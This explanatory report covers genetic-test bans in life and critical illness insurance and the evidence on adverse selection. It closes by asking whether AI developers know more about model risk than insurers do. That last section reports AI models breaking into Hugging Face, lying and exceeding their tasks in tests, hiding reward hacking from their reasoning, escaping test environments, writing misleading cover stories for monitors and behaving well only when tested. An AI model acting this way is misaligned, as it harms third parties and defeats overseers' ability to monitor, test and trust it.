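- A$200,000 for critical illness
- A$4,000 a month for income protection

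The Australian system resembled Britain's but gave customers less protection. Britain's life insurance limit was about twice as high. Above the limit, British insurers could ask about only one disease, while Australian insurers could ask for genetic results in general. The British government was also a party to its agreement and had to approve any new test. In Australia, the insurers wrote the rules, set an end date of 2024 and checked their own compliance.

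Few customers seem to have known about Australia's moratorium. *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia* reports a survey of people who had been offered genetic testing. Of the 340 who answered a question about the moratorium, 84% had never heard of it. *Health professionals' views and experiences of the Australian moratorium on genetic testing* reports interviews with 23 clinicians who regularly discussed genetic tests with patients. They said the moratorium reassured some people, but they worried that it had an end date, that the industry regulated itself and that the financial limits were too low for patients' needs. A minority thought self-regulation was good enough.

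One weakness of those interviews is that clinicians meet the patients who are worried about insurance, not the ones who buy it without trouble. The researchers weren't neutral either, since *Uninsurable because of a genetic test* mentions their own calls for government regulation. But the low limits and the end date were written into the moratorium itself. In June 2023 researchers at Monash University concluded that the moratorium had failed to prevent discrimination. The government held two public consultations and introduced a bill in November 2025.

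The Senate Economics Legislation Committee (2026) found broad support for the ban in the submissions it received. It called Australians' worries about insurers' use of their genetic information "well-founded", according to *Genetic test ban awaits Senate nod*, and recommended that the Senate pass the bill. However, Riskinfo's *FAAA Raises Concerns Over Genetic Test Bill* (2026) reported that an association of financial advisers feared people with very bad results could take advantage of insurers. Sophie Scamps, an independent MP, supported the ban in *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* but warned that ministers could later use regulations to override its definition of genetic testing.

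Parliament passed the act on 1 April 2026, and it took effect on 8 October. Life insurers may no longer seek genetic test results or use them against an applicant, however large the policy. They also may not ask whether applicants or their genetic relatives have taken a test, plan to take one or have a doctor who recommended one. Without this rule, an insurer could have treated a referral to a genetics clinic as a sign of higher risk. An insurer can also break the law by requesting an applicant's complete medical records, which may contain test results.

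Insurers can still ask which diseases doctors have diagnosed in an applicant or their relatives, even if a genetic test led to the diagnosis. They may also use a test result that the applicant volunteers, but only with written consent and only if it doesn't make the offer worse. An insurer that breaks the rules faces a criminal penalty of up to 60 penalty units (about A$20,000 at the unit's value when the act passed) and a civil penalty of up to 5,000 units (about A$1.65 million).

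### How the rules compare

| Rule | Insurance covered | Type of rule | Limit above which insurers may demand results | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK code, 2018 | Mainly life, critical illness and income protection | Consent, for good results only; duty to disclose Huntington's results above the limit | £500,000 of life cover | None in law |
| US GINA, 2008 | Health | Full ban | None | $100 a day per person affected, before inflation |
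| Canada, 2017 | All | Consent | None | C$1 million and five years in prison |
| Florida, 2020 | Life, disability, long-term care | Full ban | None | Set by general insurance law |
| Australian moratorium, 2019 | Life | Consent below the limit, duty to disclose above it | A$500,000 of death cover | None in law |
| Australian act, 2026 | Life | Consent, for good results only | None | A$1.65 million |

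In most other US states, the law comes closest to letting life insurers use genetic tests freely. In practice, insurers there have generally asked for existing results rather than ordering new tests, so applicants face something more like a duty to disclose.

Other countries have tightened their rules too. The reinsurer Swiss Re's *Evolving genetic regulatory frameworks for Life & Health insurers across the globe* compares the rules in 16 countries and territories in 2016 and 2024. The number with no rules or only self-regulation fell from eleven to five, and the number with a legal prohibition rose from two to five. The exact counts depend on some debatable classifications. For example, Swiss Re counted Australia as having a prohibition in 2024, although the Australian Parliament didn't pass the ban until 2026.

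### The arguments on each side

Life insurers mainly argue that they can set the price only once. The UK government explains that an insurer usually assesses the customer at the start and then can't change the terms, though a claim may come up to 50 years later. An applicant who knows of a serious inherited risk could lock in an ordinary premium for decades. Travel insurers have much less reason to worry about this, because their policies are short and mostly cover emergencies.

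Insurers also say that other customers end up paying. *Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom* describes this as a cross-subsidy from people with lower genetic risk to people with higher risk. It takes no position on whether that is fair, but calls on lawmakers to work out who bears the cost and who should.

Supporters of bans think such a subsidy is acceptable because nobody chooses their genes. They also worry that people will refuse useful tests, or stay out of medical research, if they could lose their insurance over a bad result. The Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026) gave this concern as the reason for the new act.

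Prince compared the rules in Britain, Canada and Australia, partly through interviews, while the moratorium still applied in Britain and before Australia had one. HR Career's *Study plugs UK's genetic insurance rules* reports that insurers in Canada and Australia seemed to expect drastic effects, perhaps even financial collapse, if they lost access to test results. British insurers had worked under restrictions for years. Prince thought they were comfortable partly because the moratorium wasn't permanent, so they could respond if genetic science changed. People in Canada and Australia were much more likely than those in Britain to fear genetic discrimination.

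The interviews record only what people expected to happen. British insurers could still see Huntington's results for the largest policies, so we can't infer much from their calm about how they would have felt under a ban like Canada's. Prince doubted that most test results matter much to an insurer. She argued that other factors can change the effect of most gene variants, and that the conditions tests predict well are rare.

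Both sides therefore rely partly on guesses about how customers will behave. In 2018 the Australian committee was willing to accept the risk of adverse selection. Under the British code, the ABI could conclude that it no longer supported the agreement if insurers found that many people were buying cover because of undisclosed test results.

### What should a US state decide before it legislates?

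Two sisters can share a mutation but live in different states, so one may have legal protection that the other lacks. In February 2026, Prince and law student Theresa Eckel argued in *Science* that states need clearer and stronger laws for life, disability and long-term care insurance (University of Iowa College of Law, 2026). Their article, *Genetic information in insurance*, proposes questions for lawmakers to consider.

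A few months earlier, Prince had written to the National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers that was drafting a model law on life insurance for states to copy. The draft's central clause would have stopped insurers from cancelling a policy "solely" because of genetic information. Prince objected that insurers already didn't do this, so the clause would change nothing. She preferred a version that also covered refusals, limits on cover and higher premiums, and that applied even if genetic information was only part of the reason.

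The draft also required insurers to get written consent before looking at medical information. Prince thought this would do little for applicants, because a life insurer can decline to process an application from anyone who refuses. Consent protects applicants only if the law also stops insurers from penalizing a refusal, as the Canadian act tries to do.

The draft's definition of a genetic test was another problem, because it covered only tests for gene variants that cause disease or raise the risk of it. An insurer could have asked for tests showing variants that protect against disease and offered a discount to people who had them. Applicants without such a result might then have paid more, even though the insurer had never seen an unfavorable result from them. The draft also left out polygenic scores for traits such as risk tolerance or smoking, which aren't diseases but might well be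 useful to a life insurer. Prince recommended GINA's broader definition, which covers any analysis that detects a person's genetic variants, whether or not they are linked to disease.

A state could instead require insurers to justify their use of genetic information with data. Prince doubted this would settle the argument. Over the previous four years, legislators in a third of the states with such laws had introduced bills to strengthen them.

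Prince prefers a ban but would accept a cover limit as a compromise. The American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG, 2026) also suggested a limit in its comments on the model law. A limit protects ordinary buyers while letting insurers check the people who could cost them most. If someone with a very bad result buys a $200,000 policy at the standard price, the insurer may lose part of that sum. Under a ban with no limit, the same person could buy $5 million of cover at the standard price.

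## Have the genetic bans caused adverse selection, and will they?

The genetic bans have probably not caused much adverse selection so far. People who learn that they carry a dangerous gene do seem to buy more of at least one kind of insurance, but such genes are rare and few people have tested for them, so the extra claims are small relative to the very large markets. Polygenic indexes could change this, because they give everyone a result, not just members of a few families. If the indexes improve as geneticists expect and most customers know theirs, insurers may be unable to sell some kinds of cover.

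### Do people with bad results buy more insurance?

The clearest evidence comes from Huntington's disease, where known carriers were about five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance. Oster and colleagues used data from a study of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who had a close relative with the disease but hadn't taken the genetic test when they joined. Interviews about every nine months showed roughly when people bought insurance. Before testing, people who later took the test were not significantly more likely to be insured than those who never did. After a positive result, they were 47 percentage points more likely to be insured than at-risk people who never tested, which suggests that the result prompted the purchase.

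The comparison with the general population is rougher because it uses a survey of older Americans, who were on average over ten years older than the Huntington's families. Older people are more likely to own this insurance, so the age gap should make the effect look smaller than it is. The comparison between carriers and people who tested negative avoids this problem, but its sample is small, and the difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjusting for age, income and education (p = 0.06).

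About half of the known carriers had no long-term care insurance, even though it was very good value for them. Oster and colleagues suggest that some expected Medicaid, the public program for people with little money, to pay for their care. Others may have wrongly assumed that insurers would turn them down.

Alzheimer's disease allows a test of adverse selection with a gene that predicts disease less strongly but is far more common. About 15% of people carry a variant called APOE4. *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's Disease And Its Impact On Insurance Purchasing Behavior* (Zick, Mathews and colleagues, 2005) reports that one copy raises the risk of Alzheimer's two- to threefold and two copies raise it at least fifteenfold in white populations, but neither makes the disease certain.

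A trial randomly assigned 162 adult children of Alzheimer's patients to receive a risk estimate based either on their sex and family history alone or on those factors and their APOE result. Over the next year, almost 17% of those who learned that they had a higher-risk variant changed their long-term care insurance, compared with about 2% of those who learned that they didn't and 4% of those who received no APOE result. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of a change were 5.76 times as high for those who learned that they had the variant as for those who received no result.

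That ratio comes from an analysis of only 148 people, and the percentages work out to about eight people with a bad result, one with a good result and two with none. Zick and colleagues called the finding "only suggestive" after checking how much it depended on the particular people in the sample. They found no significant differences in purchases of health, life or disability insurance.

*Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's And Long-Term Care Insurance* (Taylor, Cook-Deegan and colleagues, 2010) provides somewhat firmer evidence from a second trial, in which 253 people with a parent or sibling who had Alzheimer's learned their APOE results. Of those with the risky variant, 23.7% had increased their long-term care insurance or planned to, compared with 8.7% of those with the most common combination of APOE variants. The odds were 2.31 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to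 4.81, so the true effect could be slight or very large. Counting plans as well as purchases probably overstates the effect. Everyone in both trials had watched a relative develop the disease, and Taylor and colleagues accept that such people may be unusually ready to act on a bad result.

In a separate sample of about 2,000 older people in North Carolina, Taylor and colleagues estimated that 12.7% of those with the risky variant would enter a nursing home during the follow-up, compared with 10.1% of those at average risk. That is about a quarter higher, a far smaller increase than for Huntington's. It may understate how much more these buyers would cost an insurer, because Alzheimer's leads to some of the longest and most expensive claims.

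The evidence on life insurance is thinner. Zick and colleagues cite two earlier studies of women who had tested positive for a mutation in BRCA1, a breast cancer gene, and describe their results as mixed. In their own trial, people with the risky APOE variant were slightly more likely to be considering changing their life insurance, but not significantly more likely to have done so.

The theoretical case for adverse selection is also weaker in life insurance than in long-term care insurance. A Huntington's carrier is more likely to die early, which makes life insurance better value for her. But she expects a shorter working life and expensive care, so she may value money now more than a payment after her death. Many Americans get life insurance through an employer, and a carrier who becomes too ill to work may lose it.

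None of these studies measures the effect of a ban, because long-term care insurers in most American states were free to ask about these genes but generally didn't.

### Why a fivefold response can cost so little

Suppose one adult in 10,000 carries the Huntington's mutation, every carrier knows it, and half of them buy long-term care insurance. Among a million adults, 50 would be insured carriers. If 10% of everyone else buys it too, insurers have about 100,000 other customers. Each carrier costs about 4.8 times as much as an ordinary customer (a return of $3.96 per premium dollar, compared with 82 cents), so the carriers raise the average cost of a policy by only 0.2%. The actual effect would be even smaller, because at most one in ten people at risk takes the test.

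Oster and colleagues worked out how common such carriers would have to become before they disrupted the market. They imagined a single insurer selling one policy to both ordinary customers and people who are almost certain to need care. By their estimate, ordinary customers stop buying once the premium exceeds about $1,700 a year, but the high-risk group will pay up to $6,500. When the high-risk group is small, the insurer does best by charging around $1,350 and serving both groups. Once that group exceeds about 2.5% of the population, the insurer can't profit from serving both, so it raises the premium to a level that only high-risk customers will pay.

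The change is abrupt, and exactly where it happens depends on how many people would buy at prices nobody has tried. Under another assumption about demand, it happens at 5%. Both figures are far above the roughly 0.1% of people who would have been in the high-risk group in 2009 if everyone eligible for the relevant tests had taken them.

The case for a ban depends on whether the market has passed the tipping point. Below it, consumers as a whole are better off if results stay private. Above it, letting insurers see the results would help ordinary customers, who could buy insurance again, without hurting the high-risk group, who would already be paying a high-risk price. Oster and colleagues warn that this part of their work is much more speculative than their findings on who buys insurance, because it assumes that people with other genetic risks would behave like Huntington's families.

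### Two forecasts that disagree

Actuaries have tried to forecast the cost to insurers more directly, and their estimates differ widely. Angus Macdonald and others at Heriot-Watt University spent about fifteen years modelling families with six disorders, including Huntington's, inherited breast cancer and an inherited kidney disease. They found that premiums would rise by around 1% or less if insurers couldn't use test results but could still use family history. In the announcement of his study (Canadian Institute of Actuaries, 2014), Robert Howard, a former president of the institute, said that term life insurance premiums could rise by 30% for men and 50% for women.

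Macdonald's models use yearly rates to simulate how people learn that a disease runs in the family, decide whether to test, perhaps buy insurance, and possibly fall ill or die. In the worst case, people with bad test results buy insurance at a rate of 25% a year, compared with 5% for everyone else in a large market or 1% in a small one. The insurer sets premiums using only the facts it is allowed to consider, and the model calculates how much the insurer must add to everyone's premium to cover the shortfall.

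The table gives worst-case increases in women's premiums. They come from a 2011 paper by Macdonald and Yu, as reported in *Inherited Heart Disorders and Implications for Life Insurance and Health Insurance* (Haçarız, Kleinow and Macdonald, 2018). The figures for men are a little lower.

| Type of insurance | Insurers may use family history | Insurers may not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Life, large market | 0.20% | 1.03% |
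| Life, small market | 0.60% | 2.00% |
| Critical illness, large market | 0.40% | 1.06% |
| Critical illness, small market | 1.23% | 2.85% |

If insurers cannot use family history as well as test results, the increase is two to five times as large. Most of the laws do not restrict the use of family history, so the lower figures apply to them.

Howard's model instead assumed that 75% of people with a bad result would each buy $1 million of life insurance. These buyers would also be less likely than other customers to let a policy lapse, and more likely to convert a temporary policy into a permanent one. The model included thirteen disorders and made no allowance for family history. On these assumptions, people with bad results would account for 12% of the value of all claims each year. In a version of the model where the effect has built up fully, deaths among insured people aged 20 to 60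 would cost insurers 36% more for men and 58% more for women.

The two forecasts are fairly similar on how many people with bad results would buy insurance. At Macdonald's rate of 25% a year, about 70% of them would have it within five years. But his model assumed they bought policies of ordinary size. Haçarız and colleagues say that the cost rises roughly in proportion to the amount these people buy, so if they bought five times as much as other customers, the 0.6% in the table would become about 3%. That is still far below Howard's figure, so policy size explains only part of the gap.

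Much of the rest comes from inherited heart disease. In one part of Howard's model, four heart conditions account for $305 million of the $405 million in extra claims, compared with $5 million for breast cancer and $3 million for Huntington's. Macdonald's six disorders included none of these heart conditions.

Haçarız and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that heart conditions would cost so much. They looked closely at hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, and found that some medical studies of "sudden cardiac death" had counted patients whom doctors had revived. Some counts of deaths from heart failure also included people who had received a transplant. Among patients aged 30 to 59, the reported death rate was about 0.9% a year, but only about 0.56% a year had actually died. A forecaster who took the published rate literally would overstate deaths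 by about 60%. (Howard took his death rates from medical experts, so this mistake may or may not have affected his results.)

Relatively few people could hide this condition from an insurer. Doctors normally offer the gene test only to relatives of someone already diagnosed, so the applicant has a family history to report. The first patient in each family can't hide the diagnosis either. In a family of five, the other four would include two carriers on average, and about half of people offered the test decline it, which leaves one carrier who knows. Most of the mutations also act early, so by age 20 many carriers probably have a thickened heart that an ordinary scan can detect. But some people with a mutation never develop the disease, so a positive result is a weaker predictor than Howard's figures suggest.

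Macdonald helped to write this critique of a rival forecast, and his group had not yet finished its own model of the heart conditions. Adding more diseases will raise his totals. But the evidence on buyers also makes it hard to believe Howard's assumption that three-quarters of all people with bad results would buy $1 million policies. Half of the Huntington's carriers in Oster's study passed up a policy worth several times its price, and the APOE trial detected no significant rise in life insurance purchases.

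Investors could make such large sums possible by paying the premiums in return for the payout. *Will genetic test results be monetized in life insurance?* argues that this would usually be a poor gamble, because even a death rate that looks high leaves most people alive for decades. If a condition kills 1% of carriers each year, about 74% will not have died of it after thirty years. Investors could also lose money if doctors found a treatment. *Genetic testing and actuarial science* also casts doubt on whether anyone could gamble successfully on genetic results.

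Howard's work remained influential, though. The Society of Actuaries (2018) adapted his model to life insurance in the United States, but noted that the results of earlier forecasts had "varied widely" with their methods and assumptions. Another report by Howard, listed in the Canadian Institute of Actuaries' research from 2016, covered critical illness insurance. According to Azevedo and colleagues, it also predicted high levels of adverse selection, from known rare mutations for six conditions.

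### What has happened under the bans?

Insurance markets have survived these restrictions. *The Potential Economic Impact of a Ban*, written before Canada passed its law, observed that life insurers in many European countries couldn't see customers' genetic test results, without apparent ill effects of any importance. British insurers still sell a lot of critical illness cover. Azevedo and colleagues cite about 484,000 policies sold alongside life insurance in 2022 and another 94,000 sold separately.

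These signs suggest that the market is working, but they don't measure what the restrictions cost. A 2% increase in premiums could easily go unnoticed because death rates, interest rates and competition also affect prices. Britain's restrictions are also only partial.

Canada's law is even harder to judge by its early results. Someone who bought life insurance at 35 in 2018 because of a bad genetic test result may not die until the 2040s or later, and Howard's largest figures are for a market where such customers have accumulated for decades. A few quiet years after 2017 are therefore compatible with both forecasts, although a rush of million-dollar applications from people in affected families would have supported Howard's.

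Bans also make their own effects hard to measure. An insurer can count customers who died of Huntington's, but if it may not ask about tests, it can't tell which of them knew they were carriers when they applied. Researchers would need test dates and results from clinics, linked to insurance purchases before and after the law changed, and ideally a comparison group from a place where the law stayed the same. RAND's *Assessing the Impact of Developments in Genetic Testing on Insurers' Risk Exposure*, which the Association of British Insurers commissioned, was an initial attempt at a framework for judging the risk.

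### What could polygenic scores do?

Everything so far concerns genes with large effects. With a polygenic index, which adds up many small genetic effects, almost anyone can learn whether their risk of heart disease is above or below average, even if they have no sick relatives. Some consumer tests that provide these scores now cost less than $150, and Britain's National Health Service has begun trials that could give millions of patients their scores.

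In the latest version of their study, from May 2026, Azevedo and colleagues estimate how this could affect critical illness insurance. They used genetic and medical data on 446,570 people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British health research project. In their scenario, everyone buys a policy at 35 that pays a lump sum if they develop a covered disease by 65. The insurer can use many facts about each applicant, including weight, smoking, blood pressure and family history of illness, but no genetic results.

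The researchers first used the non-genetic facts to define a standard class of everyone whose risk was within 25% of the average. They then added the polygenic indexes to see how much risk varied within that class.

The researchers could not observe future scores, so they estimated them from heritability, the share of the variation in disease risk that comes from genes. Their low estimate counts only the variation that scientists can attribute to a set of commonly measured genetic variants. Their high estimate comes from comparing identical twins with non-identical twins and assumes that identical twins resemble each other more only because they share more genes.

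They treated today's score as a noisy version of the future one. If R² is the share of variation in risk that a score explains, then:

noise in today's score = 1 − (today's R² ÷ future R²)

Today's prostate cancer score explains 9.9% of the variation. If the future score explains 18%, the low estimate, then 45% of the variation in today's score is noise. If it explains 57%, the high estimate, then 83% is noise. With these noise estimates, the researchers could simulate future scores for each participant consistent with that person's current score and medical history.

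For prostate cancer, the spread in risk becomes very wide. With future scores on the low estimate, men in the standard class have a 0.4% risk at the 5th percentile and a 16.5% risk at the 95th. On the high estimate, the risk at the 95th percentile is 31.4%, and the safest men have almost none.

The table shows the implicit tax, which is the markup a person pays for sharing a policy with everyone riskier. Hendren estimated it at 7–35% in working markets and 43–83% where insurers refused to sell.

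| Disease covered | No genetic scores | Today's scores | Future scores, low estimate | Future scores, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 7% | 118% | over 1,000% | over 1,000% |
| Breast cancer (women) | 7% | 37% | 58% | 110% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 18% | 65% | 134% |
| Colorectal cancer | 6% | 27% | 62% | 410% |
| Prostate cancer (men) | 6% | 60% | 87% | 427% |
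| Schizophrenia | 6% | 42% | 178% | over 1,000% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 6% | 37% | 71% | over 1,000% |
| Several diseases, men | 9% | 31% | 54% | 244% |
| Several diseases, women | 9% | 27% | 46% | 146% |

The differences between diseases depend mainly on how much the score adds to what the insurer already knows. Today's heart disease score adds little, because blood pressure, smoking and other ordinary facts already predict a lot. The prostate cancer score adds about eight times as much. The huge figures for Alzheimer's and schizophrenia are partly an effect of the formula. Few people develop either disease between 35 and 65, so most customers' risks are close to zero, and even a small absolute difference becomes a very large percentage.

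The last two rows are the most realistic, because people usually buy critical illness cover for many diseases at once. The men's policy covers every disease in the table except breast cancer, and the women's policy covers all except prostate cancer. Combining diseases reduces the tax, because a man with a bad prostate score may have a good heart score. With today's scores, both policies stay within the range for working markets. Under the low estimate for future scores, both enter the range where insurers refused to sell. A man at the 5th percentile would then have a 7.8% chance of a payout, compared with 50.4% at the 95th.

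Azevedo and colleagues also calculated the tax if insurers charged everyone the same price, regardless of health, habits or family history. Even without genetic scores, it would be 69% for the men's combined policy and 65% for the women's. By this measure, ignoring all of this information would do more damage than ignoring future genetic scores on the low estimate.

### Would people use what they knew?

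These figures assume that everyone knows their score. If only 10% of customers did, there would be little adverse selection even with the best future scores. If half did, taxes on the single-disease policies would still be worryingly high with future scores. Taxes on the combined policies would be just below the danger range on the low estimate and inside it on the high one. *A simulation study for multifactorial genetic disorders* also found that critical illness premiums depended most on the accuracy of the scores, and substantially on the share of people who knew their scores.

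The implicit tax measures only the spread of risk, so it can't show how many people would stop buying. To estimate that, Azevedo and colleagues built a small model of a policy covering heart problems. They used answers to an American survey about gambling with income to estimate roughly how much each person would pay to avoid a loss. They set up the model so that 30% of people buy when nobody has a genetic score, as in the British market. The share falls to 21.4% with today's scores and to zero under either estimate of future scores.

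That collapse is less certain than it sounds. To match industry figures, the researchers assumed that only half of all premiums go to paying claims, so customers already pay about twice what their cover is worth on average. A market with such high costs can absorb little additional cost. Azevedo and colleagues stress that their model is very simple and that others might give different results. However, they deliberately chose heart disease, where selection is relatively weak, to make the market less likely to collapse.

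The main results also depend on several simplifications. The data cover only people of European ancestry, because good scores for other groups don't exist yet. In the model, nobody lets a policy lapse, and falling ill at 36 counts the same as falling ill at 64. Doctors might find better ways to predict disease without genetic data, which would let insurers catch up, although progress has been slow. The researchers don't say when the scores will reach either estimate.

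The biggest uncertainty is how people would behave. In the model, customers combine their genetic score with everything else they know and arrive at the correct risk. Real people may misunderstand the score, forget it or never think of it when buying insurance. Even the Huntington's carriers often went without cover, and a man who learns that his risk of prostate cancer is 8% instead of 5% has much less reason to buy insurance than they did. But there are many more people like him. Premiums will also rise for everyone who keeps the policy if enough of the safer customers decide they don't need it.

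Life insurance looks less exposed for now. Genes explain about 25% of the variation in adult lifespan, according to twin studies cited by Azevedo and colleagues, and existing genetic scores for lifespan predict it poorly. Scores for particular diseases may be more useful. In *Genetic risk scores in life insurance underwriting*, Karlsson Linnér and Koellinger tested these scores against survival in an American survey. Azevedo and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that paper, describe the scores as about as good as the facts life insurers traditionally use.

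The bans have caused little apparent adverse selection so far, but that is only limited reassurance about the future. Ignoring the results of Huntington's tests cost insurers little because very few customers had a bad result, even if those few bought much more insurance. A good polygenic index would give millions of people new information about their own risk, so even a small change in how much insurance each of them buys could matter. Azevedo and colleagues conclude that a ban on its own could then leave everyone worse off in some markets. The ban would be meant to protect people with bad scores from high premiums, but they would be unable to buy the policies at all if insurers stopped selling them.

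## Do AI developers know more about model risk than insurers and regulators?

Developers know more than insurers and regulators about what their models can do, how the models behave in tests and how well the safeguards hold. They usually know less than their customers about how people use the models, and their own models sometimes surprise them. Developers are therefore as uncertain as everyone else about some of the risks they might seem to have private knowledge of. As with genetic scores, what a developer knows can cause adverse selection only if it improves predictions of losses.

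### Who knows which part of the risk?

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills. The agent makes a million payments a year, and in one of every 10,000 it tries something it shouldn't, such as paying a fake invoice. Safeguards stop 95% of these attempts. Each attempt that gets through costs $20,000 on average.

expected loss = payments × rate of bad attempts × share that gets past the safeguards × average cost

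That gives 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × $20,000, or $100,000 a year.

The developer has tested how often the model makes such attempts and how often the safeguards hold. If the developer privately knows that the safeguards stop only 80% of the attempts, the expected loss is $400,000. But the company using the agent knows what it lets the agent do. If the company caps each payment at $1,000, it loses at most $20,000 a year because of the weaker safeguards.

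| Part of the risk | Who is likely to know most | What others can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (what the model can do) | Developer | Outsiders can test models on sale, but rarely internal ones |
| Behaviour (what it tends to do) | Developer | Customers see the failures that reach them |
| Strength of safeguards | Developer | Outside testers can try to get past them |
| How customers use the model | Deployer | Insurers can ask on the application form |
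| Size of losses | Nobody yet, but insurers may come to | Lawsuits and news reports give a few examples |

An insurer that pays claims for hundreds of businesses will learn what a wrong payment or a leaked file usually costs. A developer can't learn this from testing, and a single business has too few losses to learn it from its own records. But the insurer will have this advantage only for the kinds of loss that happen often enough to produce claims.

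Adverse selection also depends on who is buying the insurance. The company with the bill-paying agent doesn't see the developer's test results, so it won't know to buy more cover if the safeguards are weak, and a failure would surprise both the company and its insurer. The developer's knowledge can cause adverse selection in the developer's own liability policy. In the company's policy, adverse selection can come from what the company knows about how it uses the agent.

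### What can only the developer see?

The knowledge gap is widest for models that a developer uses itself but doesn't sell. Mills reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Outsiders learn only a little about such models from what the companies choose to show. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders can tell from the proof that the model is very good at mathematics, but not whether it stays within the limits its developer sets.

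A model can cause losses before it has any customers. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 95% of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an unreleased model. An insurer could have tested every product OpenAI sold without testing that model.

Developers also learn about new products before anyone else can test them. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarized The Wall Street Journal's account of internal tests in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Its predecessor,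 GPT-6 Astra, had gone on sale earlier that month. An outsider who tested the predecessor would have had little reason to expect these problems.

This shows that a developer can have important private information, but it isn't an example of adverse selection, because OpenAI cancelled the release and the news came out. Customers can't make claims over a model they never received. An insurer should worry more about a model that barely passes its developer's tests and then goes on sale. Outsiders will know how close the result was only if the developer publishes it or has to report it.

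Developers also have private information from training, which outsiders can't observe. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google re-examined a small training run that had put pressure on what the model wrote in its step-by-step reasoning. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, but hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

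Someone who only read the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating less. In a similar run without the pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often, so the pressure probably caused the change. Only Google could have reported this, because no one else had the records. But the run wasn't part of any model Google sells, so an insurer couldn't use the result to price a policy. It is more useful as a warning to anyone who checks models by reading their reasoning.

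Developers also keep records of incidents. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating cases in which models had got around safeguards, escaped from sealed test environments or tried to avoid monitoring. Many of the cases were not public.

That number is less alarming than it sounds, partly because developers run hundreds of thousands of tests. A model that misbehaves in 4% of 500,000 runs produces 20,000 incidents. In some tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from the test environment in 1.5% of runs, but these were runs in which escaping was the only way to complete the task. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. An insurer that saw the full list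 would still have to work out which few incidents were likely to lead to claims.

### When developers are surprised too

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how little a developer may understand about its own models. Jackson and Ford describe several warnings that OpenAI missed:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching parts of the internet that were off limits.
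- On 27 June, a different team followed up an automated security alert and found evidence of the message board.
- On 5 July, an outage on the message board triggered a security incident.
- On 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about another week to work out what was happening.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). For a day or two, then, readers of Hugging Face's announcement may have known about a break-in that OpenAI hadn't yet traced to its own agents.

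OpenAI also revised its view of the cause. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had turned to unacceptable methods because their tasks were hard. The first explanation would lead an underwriter to ask how well OpenAI seals its test environments, and the second to ask how it trains its models.

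Some OpenAI staff had private information about this risk in June. But adverse selection depends on what the people who buy the insurance know, and a company's insurance manager may never hear what a safety team saw in May. Mills found a similar divide in November, when several employees of frontier developers said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. By contrast, when a Huntington's carrier applies for insurance after seeing her test result, the person who knows about the risk is also the buyer.

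A developer can also miss something because nobody has thought to test for it. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. This matters because such a model could more easily hide its plans from a monitor that reads the reasoning. According to Cheng, nobody knew about the ability when the model came out because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. (Google may have run private tests of its own, so this is partly a guess.)

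Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognizes 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. The developer will measure a rate of only 0.4%, and so will an insurer with full access to the test logs. Making the developer share its results wouldn't help, because the developer doesn't know the true rate either.

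Mills's sources said that some of the most advanced internal models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on whether the model could detect that it was being tested and deliberately do badly. If models get better at deceiving the people who test and monitor them, developers' test results will become less useful to everyone, including the developers.

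### What can outsiders check for themselves?

Outsiders can learn quite a lot about a model's capabilities. ExploitGym, a benchmark built by university researchers, tests whether a model can turn each of 898 known flaws in real software into a working attack. Willison reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and the older GPT-5.4 on 54. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on fewer than Opus 4.6, so an underwriter can't assume that a newer model is better at hacking. But the researchers still depended on the cooperation of the developers, who gave feedback on the benchmark and helped to run it.

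Using only public evidence, outsiders could confirm one of Anthropic's important claims about Mythos, a model most of them couldn't use, but another remained uncertain. Skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and had been released without causing a disaster. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, concluded that Mythos really was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether the model had made a practical difference to finding flaws. More had come to light after Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners, but spending on looking for them had also jumped.

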